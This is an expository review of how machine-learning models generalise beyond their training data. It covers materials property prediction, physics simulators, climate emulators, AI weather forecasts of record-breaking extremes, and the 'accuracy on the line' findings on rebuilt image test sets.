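### A few examples of the missing element

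Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, tested this explanation by changing how ALIGNN represents elements. The error for unseen oxygen compounds was 2.83 eV/atom when the input only named each element, 0.92 when it contained no information about elements, and 0.75 when it gave chemical properties sorted into bins. Naming the elements gave larger errors than leaving them out for five of the six elements tested. The network never learns how to use the name of an element missing from its training data, so that name can add an arbitrary error to the prediction.

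The representation mattered much less once the training set included a few compounds with the missing element. With the binned properties, two such compounds cut the error for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%, and ten brought the error for all six elements below 0.2 eV/atom. Retraining did more than correct a constant bias. In a separate run for hydrogen, retraining with ten compounds reduced the error from 1.62 to 0.14, while using the same ten to rescale and shift the old predictions reduced it to 0.59. A million materials without hydrogen had made predictions worse, so the network needed examples that contained hydrogen. Measurements from other cell lines helped in a similar way in the Virtual Cell Challenge.

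### Extreme properties

A material can also be new because the value to be predicted is more extreme than any in training. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, fitted models to alloys from a 2018 database and tested them on alloys added by 2021. The highest formation energy in training was 1.6 eV/atom, but some new alloys reached 4.4. The table gives root mean squared errors in eV/atom.

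| | Within the training range | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, fully retrained | 0.332 | 2.778 |
| Simple regression on hand-made features | 0.240 | 2.262 |
| Simple regression on features from pretrained networks | 0.151 | 0.881 |

Sugiura and Mizoguchi conclude that "simplicity enables extrapolation", but above the training range, a simple regression on hand-made features did only a little better than the network. Most of the improvement came from the pretrained features, which were taken from three networks. The fully retrained model was a single network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. Over all the new alloys, boosted trees had a lower error than the regression on hand-made features, 0.537 against 0.702.

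Results for molecules favour more complex models. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on molecules whose properties had unusually high or low values. Even the best model's error was on average three times as large on these molecules as on ordinary ones. GotenNet, a network that uses the three-dimensional positions of atoms, was the most accurate on seven of the ten properties tested. Pretraining reduced the error of three chemical language models by 12% to 35% on ordinary molecules, but made almost no difference on the extreme ones.

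GotenNet also has physical symmetries built in, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. A network that is complex in other ways can still have the right restrictions for its subject. But no single design is best everywhere. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) compared 12 graph networks on 1,375 materials tests and found that some older ones were still competitive.

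### Pretrained physics simulators

Physics foundation models are pretrained networks that predict how a system such as a wave or a fluid will develop. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs on eight simulated systems. Each design came in three pretrained sizes and one version without pretraining. The 25 test conditions varied in how complex the starting state was and how much the system changed between frames. Only three of them appeared in training.

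When the amount of change per frame was outside the training range, error was on average 4.2 times as high as on familiar conditions for small pretrained models, 6.3 times for large ones, and 3.2 times for networks without pretraining. Increasing model size often helped more on familiar conditions than on shifted ones.

A higher ratio, like a larger drop in score, doesn't mean that a model is worse. If a larger model cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.05 on familiar conditions and from 0.40 to 0.30 on shifted ones, the ratio rises from 4 to 6 even though the larger model is better on both. Across all 25 conditions, the large model was the most accurate of the three sizes in 23 of the 40 combinations of design and system. But the small model was more accurate in a quarter of the comparisons between a small model and a larger one of the same design.

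Pretraining also had mixed effects. It increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations, and by 2.3% on average. This average increase is due to two results for the system that was easiest for most models, where pretraining increased the error by 199% and 64%. Without those two results, pretraining reduced the error by about 4.5% on average.

Changing the training data produced the same contrast between ratios and errors. When Chu and colleagues trained on a larger share of complex examples, the average error with an unfamiliar amount of change per frame fell slightly, from 0.436 to 0.424, but the ratio of this error to the error on familiar conditions rose from 4.3 to 5.0.

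## Climate and weather beyond the record

Climate scientists and weather forecasters both have to predict conditions that nobody has recorded. In climate projection, a linear rule has outperformed a network with more than 100 million parameters. In weather forecasting, the main alternative to large networks is a physical simulation that is also enormous, so comparing the two tests the value of built-in physical knowledge rather than simplicity.

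### One map, scaled up or down

An Earth system model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Simulating one emission pathway (a possible future course of greenhouse gases and other pollutants) can take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so climate centres run only a few. A climate emulator learns from those runs to estimate the full model's output, rather than the real climate, under other pathways.

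The most common emulator may be linear pattern scaling, which works in two steps. If $x_t$ is all the carbon dioxide emitted from 1850 to year $t$, the emulator first estimates global warming $\hat T_t$ and then the change $\hat y_{s,t}$ at each location $s$:

$$\hat T_t = a + b\,x_t, \qquad \hat y_{s,t} = c_s + d_s\,\hat T_t.$$

Suppose that $a$ and $c_s$ are zero and $b$ is 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. A pathway with 4 trillion tonnes of emissions then leads to 1.8 °C of global warming. At an Arctic location with $d_s = 2.5$, the estimated warming is 4.5 °C. Halving the emissions halves the warming there and everywhere else, because the numbers $d_s$ form a fixed map of where warming is strong or weak, and global warming only scales it.

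*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested linear pattern scaling on ClimateBench, a benchmark based on a Norwegian climate model. An earlier test had given linear pattern scaling the true global temperatures from the test pathway, which the other emulators didn't get. The 2024 paper removed that advantage by estimating global temperature from emissions. Its version of the method has two parameters for each of 13,824 grid cells, or about 28,000 in all, while ClimaX, a pretrained weather and climate network, has 108 million parameters. The table gives errors in the regional pattern for 2080–2100, divided by the global average change.

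| | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | **0.079** | 0.085 |
| Rain and snow | **1.87** | 2.19 |
| Heavy rain and snow | **2.25** | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | **6.69** |

The linear method did better than ClimaX on three of the four variables. It did worse on the temperature difference between day and night, which depends strongly on aerosols such as soot. ClimaX receives data on aerosols, while the linear method uses only carbon dioxide. ClimaX also predicted the global average of three variables better, and each method did better on six of the benchmark's 12 scores.

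### Three simulations or fifty

The result for temperature was not very surprising, because warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions. But rainfall responds to warming in more complicated ways, so a flexible network should have had the advantage. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the networks had fitted internal variability, the natural fluctuations that occur even without a change in emissions and can last for decades. If a region happened to have a wet 2040s in the training runs, a network can learn to associate that decade's emissions with rain.

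Climate scientists reduce this noise by running the same pathway several times from slightly different starting conditions and averaging the results. ClimateBench averages three runs. If the runs are independent, this leaves 58% of the noise's standard deviation, while averaging 50 runs would leave 14%.

Lütjens and colleagues tested their explanation on a German climate model with 50 runs per pathway. They trained linear pattern scaling and a neural network on averages of different numbers of randomly chosen runs, then scored both against the average of all 50. The network was an older design from the benchmark, not ClimaX, and had 485,000 parameters. For rain and snow, the linear method was better with three runs, the two were level with about six, and the network was better with more. With all 50, the regional error was 0.075 mm a day for the network and 0.079 for the linear method. For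 temperature, the linear method was better with any number of runs, and with all 50 its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

This is another example of the trade-off between bias and variance. In a small artificial climate where the true response was known, most of the network's error with two runs came from variance, while the linear rule's error included a large bias that more runs could not reduce. The network became more accurate than the linear rule at about three runs. Standard precautions against overfitting had filtered out the fast fluctuations but not the slow ones, which look more like a response to emissions.

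The network's lead on rainfall is only about 5%. Some of that may come from Lütjens and colleagues stopping training when the test error stopped improving, but they didn't tune the network's settings. Chance also matters, since the network won on rainfall with some sets of three runs. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) kept the same conclusions in the published version, *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators*.

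Neither comparison tested a large distribution shift. The training data included one pathway with low emissions and two with high emissions, and the test pathway lay between them, so its total carbon dioxide was within the training range. The linear method's success on rainfall is therefore better evidence about noise than about extrapolation. Lütjens and colleagues suggest adding a pathway with lower emissions than any in training. Linear pattern scaling is known to break down on some unusual pathways, such as those where the temperature passes a target and later falls back.

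### Equations instead of simplicity

Weather forecasters have traditionally relied on physical simulation. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It is a complex predictor by size, since it calculates how the air changes in roughly 860 million boxes. These boxes come from dividing the atmosphere into columns about 9 km apart and 137 levels.

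A physics-based weather model is supposed to handle conditions outside past experience because its equations for moving air and heat are the same on a record-breaking day as on an ordinary one. In Lukas's terms, the equations are a fence rather than a leash, though this fence is built from knowledge of the subject instead of a limit on the number of inputs. Learned weather models such as GraphCast are neural networks fitted to about 40 years of past weather without these equations, and the patterns they found are not guaranteed to continue beyond that record.

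*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The data on past weather came from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. A heat record was any temperature above the highest for that place and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records on land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

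Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). But HRES was better at almost every lead time for all three kinds of records. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if a soft upper limit kept their forecasts near the old record.

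### Averages and record days

Later studies in 2026 offered another explanation. The learned models in this comparison were deterministic, meaning they gave one number for each place and time, and training them to minimise squared error makes that number an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. Even if the model has learned the probabilities exactly, it will forecast 40 °C, which is below the record and 2 °C too low whenever the record is broken.

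Scoring only the days on which a record fell also rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often. A forecaster who always predicted 42 °C would score well on those days and be badly wrong on the others. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues added checks for it, including one that selected cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

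But averaging can't be the whole explanation. A single simulation of the same day would give 38 °C or 42 °C, so on record days it would be off by 4 °C half the time. Its mean squared error would be 8, against 4 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage on record days.

For temperature, part of that advantage came from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues' main analysis compared the learned models' forecasts with ERA5, but compared HRES with its own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same references for all models. For two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own estimate was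 the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either reference.

### Scoring every day

A fairer score includes the days without a record. Let $r$ be the old record, $p(z)$ the forecast probability that the temperature exceeds $z$, and $o(z)$ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The score for one day is

$$\int_r^\infty \big(p(z) - o(z)\big)^2\,dz,$$

and lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of a temperature exactly 1 °C above the record and an 80% chance of no record. If the temperature does reach that level, the score is 0.64. If there is no record, it is 0.04, so false alarms count as well as misses. The Brier score uses only the squared difference at $z = r$, so it measures whether a record was forecast but not how large it was.

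In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues applied the first of these scores to the same four models. They first turned each single-number forecast into probabilities, using the weather that had followed similar forecasts. For example, if 42 °C has often followed a forecast of 40 °C, a new forecast of 40 °C implies a substantial probability of 42 °C. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time.

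These scores measure potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year they tested it on. A forecaster would have to fit it to earlier years. Biegert and colleagues also describe parallel work on 2022 in which all models shared the same starting data and reference. In that work, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.

Newer learned models produce probabilities directly by generating an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history. In October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European centre's 50-member physical ensemble, using forecasts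 for land in 2022 and the records of 1979–2017. The table gives the improvement in the Brier score for heat records three days ahead, and the share of records hotter than every ensemble member at lead times of up to five days.

| | Improvement over the physical ensemble | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | | 39–45% |
| The same with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
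| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction is a simple formula with a few coefficients for each place and lead time, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement and missed about as few records. Much of the raw physical ensemble's disadvantage therefore came from local bias and too narrow a spread, which can be fixed without a better model of the atmosphere. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer comparison. Both learned models still beat it on the Brier score.

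### What counts as the truth

These results also depend on the reference data. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the European centre's operational estimate contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The learned models clearly performed better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational estimate as the truth. When they used ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

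Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physical ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those in the main comparison. The station data are the best evidence because neither learned model trained on them directly, although both reference datasets incorporate them.

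Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, perform when a record is broken by a wide margin. For heat forecasts two days ahead, scored against ERA5, the learned models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble's at the old record. At two standard deviations above it (measured by how much a month's highest temperature varies from year to year), they were 55% to 62% better.

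Most of that larger lead came from days when no such extreme occurred. The physical ensemble forecast these extremes about eight times as often as they happened, and the many false alarms worsened its score. When the extremes happened, three of the four learned models scored worse than the physical ensemble. There were only 28 such cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and some may belong to the same heatwave. When extreme cold occurred, all four learned models scored better than the physical ensemble. For wind, results varied by model, and one learned model was consistently worse than the physical ensemble.

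A good score also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) examined forecasts of daily maximum temperatures up to a week ahead. WeatherNext 2 had a better Brier score for records than the physical ensemble, but it predicted 37% as many records as occurred, while the physical ensemble predicted 109%. A simple statistical correction reduced WeatherNext 2's average error from 0.96 to 0.69 °C but raised its predicted number of records to about twice the true number. The correction assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve, and a bell curve that fits ordinary days well can still give the wrong probabilities for the rarest ones.

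### Storms stronger than any in training

Zhang and colleagues define a case as out-of-distribution if any variable is outside its past range at that location. Such a case can still resemble a global model's training data. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, and the network uses the same parameters for both cities. Similarly, a compound with an element missing from the training data can still be close to the training materials.

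Some of the records were not new to the model, even locally. Wessel and colleagues counted records against 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. A temperature above the record for 1979–2017 could therefore have been below one in the training data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues counted records against 1979–2021 instead, the learned models kept their advantage on heat and cold.

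A stronger test removes the extremes from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on data from 1979–2015 with all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, removed. They then tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. It couldn't forecast these storms accurately, but its accuracy on global weather was similar to that of a version trained on all the data, so an average score would not have revealed the failure.

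In other versions, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean region, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They report that the model showed promise in forecasting strong storms there from what it had learned elsewhere. The same group's *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025) calls this kind of transfer translocation and considers it as an explanation for GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. Translocation would help with many local records, but not with a storm stronger than any on Earth in the training period.

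Zhang and colleagues propose adding extremes from physical simulations to the training data, or building hybrid models that combine physical equations with learned parts. Both would give a learned model some of the physics in HRES's equations. The October studies did not remove heat extremes from the training data, so they can't rule out a failure like the one with cyclones. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without heat extremes, and also testing models on simulated weather that is physically possible but has never occurred.

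## Photographs collected anew: when the more accurate and often larger model also transfers better

The record-breaking days in the weather studies were obviously unlike the training data. In image recognition, one of the best-studied shifts is slight and unintended. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs by following the procedure that had produced an old test set. Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, but the models that did best on the old ones nearly always did best on the new ones too.

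### Repeating the recipe

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had compared image classifiers on its test photographs for almost a decade, often adjusting their models to raise the score. The models might therefore have been fitted to chance features of those photographs.

Recht and colleagues collected new candidate photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the source of the original ones, and used photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. As in the original project, they paid online workers to pick the pictures that showed a given category from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture. For the new test set, the researchers chose ten pictures per category that workers had picked about as often as the original ones.

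| | Original photographs | New photographs | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

All of these are neural networks except Fisher vectors, an older method. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the 1 point or so that chance could explain with 10,000 pictures.

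If years of tuning on the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than most of the others. Recht and colleagues summarise the relation as

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so a gain of one point on the old photographs came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. This doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every model's old score by the same amount, but a difference between the photographs is more likely. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidates. With pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. With the ten most-picked pictures in each category, it was 2.1 points above. All three sets had correct labels, so a small change in how easily people recognise the pictures was enough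 to move accuracy by 14 points.

They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on the new one, and the accuracy of a simpler method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

### A straight line on stretched axes

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether this regularity holds for other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted cases against its accuracy on held-out cases from the training distribution.

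They stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 84% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%, which makes sense because the last few errors are the hardest to remove. On these axes, the points often lie close to a line,

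$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v.$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

| Shift | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
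| Wildlife photographs to new camera locations, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, all the models followed the same line, from logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines (which predict from similarity to the training cases) to the latest deep networks. Changing a model's size, its penalty on large weights, the length of training or the number of training pictures only moved it along that line.

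Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties follow a bell curve in both test sets, the two accuracies fall exactly on a line. For example, if all the old pictures have difficulty 0 and all the new ones 0.3, a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 84% to 76%, and one with a skill of 0 falls from 50% to 38%. Because the model assumes that a single number describes a classifier's ability on both sets, it rules out classifiers that are good only at the old kind of picture and doesn't explain why they are rare.

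### Reading effective robustness off the line

A model's effective robustness is its height above the line, so it depends on how the line was drawn. The formula in raw percentages predicts 18.8% on the new photographs for Fisher vectors, which scored 35.1% on the old ones. They actually scored 24.1%, so this simple method seems to have an effective robustness of 5.3 points, far more than the modern networks.

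On the probit scale, Fisher vectors no longer look robust. ResNet-152's scores of 78.3% and 67.0% become 0.782 and 0.440, and AlexNet's become 0.164 and −0.151. The line through these two points has a slope of about 0.96 and an intercept of about −0.31. It predicts 25% for Fisher vectors, about a point more than the method achieved, and 72.1% for NASNet, almost exactly the true figure. Fisher vectors had seemed robust because a straight line in percentages was extended down to a score where the relation bends.

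### What the line implies for simple models

In these tests, the simple models had lower accuracy on both the old and the new pictures, and their accuracy on the new pictures was what their accuracy on the old ones predicted. They did not lie above the line, as they would have if simple models transferred better. The complex models did not lie below it, as they would have if they had relied on details of the training distribution.

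On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old photographs to 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best network's lead over random features grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. By Hand's argument about fine details, the shift should have eroded these leads. Part of the growth occurs because scores close to 100% have little room to differ. On the probit scale, the lead on CIFAR-10 stays the same and the lead on ImageNet shrinks by only about 6%.

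The line relates accuracy on the new photographs to accuracy on the old ones, not to model size. VGG-19 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-152 but is less accurate on both sets. If a small model and a large one score equally well on the old test set, the line gives no reason to expect either to do better on the new one.

### Bounds based on distance

Before these experiments, the main theory of distribution shift limited the new error by the old error plus a distance between the two distributions. The bound for changing stock markets had this form as well. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested a classic version,

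$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_{\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the errors of classifier $h$ on the old and new cases. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well the best classifier in the family $\mathcal{H}$ can tell old inputs from new ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on the old and new cases that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

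The bound gives some support to simple models. A richer family has more ways to distinguish old inputs from new ones, so its distance can be larger but never smaller. It is also more likely to contain a rule that works on both, which lowers $\lambda$. If a simple rule already works on both, a richer family can still increase the distance, but without the benefit of a lower $\lambda$.

But the bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs by shape, and all the new photographs are darker than the old ones. Another classifier can tell old from new by brightness alone, so the distance might be 0.9. With an old error of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 0.02, the bound allows an error of up to 0.97, but if the network ignores brightness, its error stays at 0.05.

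Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks on three collections of images, each divided into several types, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They tested each network on types absent from its training data. The bounds were loose mainly because the distances were large, even though some rules worked on both old and new images. The researchers then checked how well each quantity ranked the networks by their error on new types. Error on the old types had a rank correlation of 0.71 with error on the new types, while the distances had correlations of at most about 0.15. Combining distance and error on the old types with $\lambda$ gave a correlation of about 0.5 for the better versions, but calculating $\lambda$ requires labels for the new images, which a user wouldn't have. The uncertainty of the network's predictions on the new images, a measure with no theory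 behind it, had a correlation of 0.73.

The theory remains true, because it only sets an upper limit on the error. It doesn't predict the pattern Miller and colleagues found, in which accuracy on new cases is much lower than accuracy on old ones but almost fully determined by it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared carefully tuned standard training with methods designed for new environments, such as invariant risk minimisation, on seven datasets. Standard training matched the best of these methods.

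### Models above the line

Some pretrained models do lie above the line. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from 400 million web images with their captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each category, without training on the task's own examples. This is called zero-shot prediction.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet photographs. On the rebuilt test set, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. The probit line worked out above predicts 64.6% for both, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 5.5 points and ResNet-101's is close to zero. The gap was much wider on sketches of the same objects, where CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

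CLIP was also a much larger network than ResNet-101, so this comparison can't show whether data or size made the difference. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, larger networks trained on the same data had better scores but stayed on the line, which is evidence against size alone. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five other explanations: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, written descriptions in testing, and the training objective. The variety of the images was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. A larger network may still be necessary to make use of such varied data.

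Varied training data doesn't help every task in the same way. When Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, accuracy rose on both old and new cases, but the networks stayed on the same line as those without pretraining. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the variety of angles in ImageNet helps with new camera positions on the ground but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

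Zero-shot models may owe part of their advantage to never having trained on the old distribution. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without further training were well off the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on old and new pictures. CLIP was only slightly above the line in that test, despite its broader data. Further training on examples from the task tends to reduce effective robustness while raising accuracy.

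Measurements of effective robustness also depend on correct labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, and fitted the line to 67 conventionally trained classifiers. On average, 22 zero-shot image-text models were 3.7 points below the line with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. One possible reason is that the makers of ImageNet-Hard used CLIP to select the pictures, so the wrong labels may be concentrated among pictures that CLIP and similar models had classified correctly.

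Progress on the original ImageNet photographs has slowed. The best score in *VanillaBench* (2026) is 91.0%, which the model CoCa reached in 2022. Current vision models are still sensitive to changes that people can easily ignore. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), an effect like looking through textured glass reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%.

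### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of images of lymph-node tissue in which the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. The new images come from a hospital absent from the training data, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

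Another exception was random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, for which $R^2$ was only 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures themselves, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Miller and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model in which a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. When there are many inputs, a random direction is almost certainly nearly irrelevant to any given classifier, so a shift that moves the clouds in that direction harms all classifiers about equally. But equal noise in every direction does the most damage to classifiers that rely on inputs that used to vary little. The theory therefore explains why a penalty on large weights, which is a form of simplicity, improves robustness to this kind of shift.

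Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for the line on a much wider range of data. They took nine pretrained network designs, trained more than 31,000 networks further on various tasks, and tested them on 172 pairs of old and new datasets. Some pairs showed a rising line. In others, networks with nearly the same old accuracy had very different new accuracy, every network failed on the new data, or there was no visible pattern. They found no pair in which higher old accuracy systematically went with lower new accuracy. Old accuracy predicted new accuracy better than any other measure they could calculate from the old data alone, though accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted it better still.

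Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the falling patterns that Wenzel and colleagues had missed, and explain why they were missed. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten, more passes gave slightly higher accuracy on the old hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they added many classifiers trained to rely on different features, using the same penalty as in the collages of digits and photographs. When they plotted only the conventionally trained classifiers after ten passes, with all ten networks in one chart, they saw the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had reported instead of the falling one.

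Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between accuracy on old and new cases, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On those four, someone who picks the model with the best accuracy on old cases will miss the one that does best on new cases. This doesn't contradict the overall trend across designs, because a better design can raise both accuracies while longer training raises one and lowers the other.

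### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the correlation between accuracy on the old and new distributions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including those the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Networks that did better on the old distribution also did better on the new one when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

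They repeated this with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the type of object was linked to the region in the training data. The relation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on other data was negative when the networks fit wrong labels perfectly, and positive when there were no wrong labels. It was also positive, though weaker, when the networks did not fit the wrong labels perfectly because they were narrower, had a stronger penalty or stopped training early.

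The proposed mechanism is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task. Each such feature has a small weight and does little harm on familiar cases. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each irrelevant feature, and a shift moves each one by 1 in the harmful direction. With ten such features, a case that scored +2 falls to +1, and the classifier still gets it right. With 50, the score falls to −3, and the classifier gets it wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that, under conditions like these, the probability of an error approaches 1 exponentially as the number of irrelevant features in use grows.

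More data made this worse in their simulations. If 10% of labels are wrong, 1,000 training cases contain 100 wrong labels and 100,000 contain 10,000, so the classifier needs more irrelevant features to fit them. As the amount of data grew, accuracy rose on the old distribution and fell on the new one. This is one of the clearest arguments for limiting a model's flexibility, but in the experiments, higher accuracy on the old distribution went with lower accuracy on the new one only when the data had both wrong labels and a shortcut.

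### Do the benchmarks test the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks can't support the conclusion that shortcuts do little harm in practice. The line seems to imply this, since models that use shortcuts would score well on old cases and badly on new ones. But if cows stand on grass in both the old and the new photographs, relying on grass helps on both. To reveal the shortcut, the new photographs must break or reverse the link between cows and grass strongly enough to hurt models that use it. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions for such a test and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold, yet most leading benchmarks show one.

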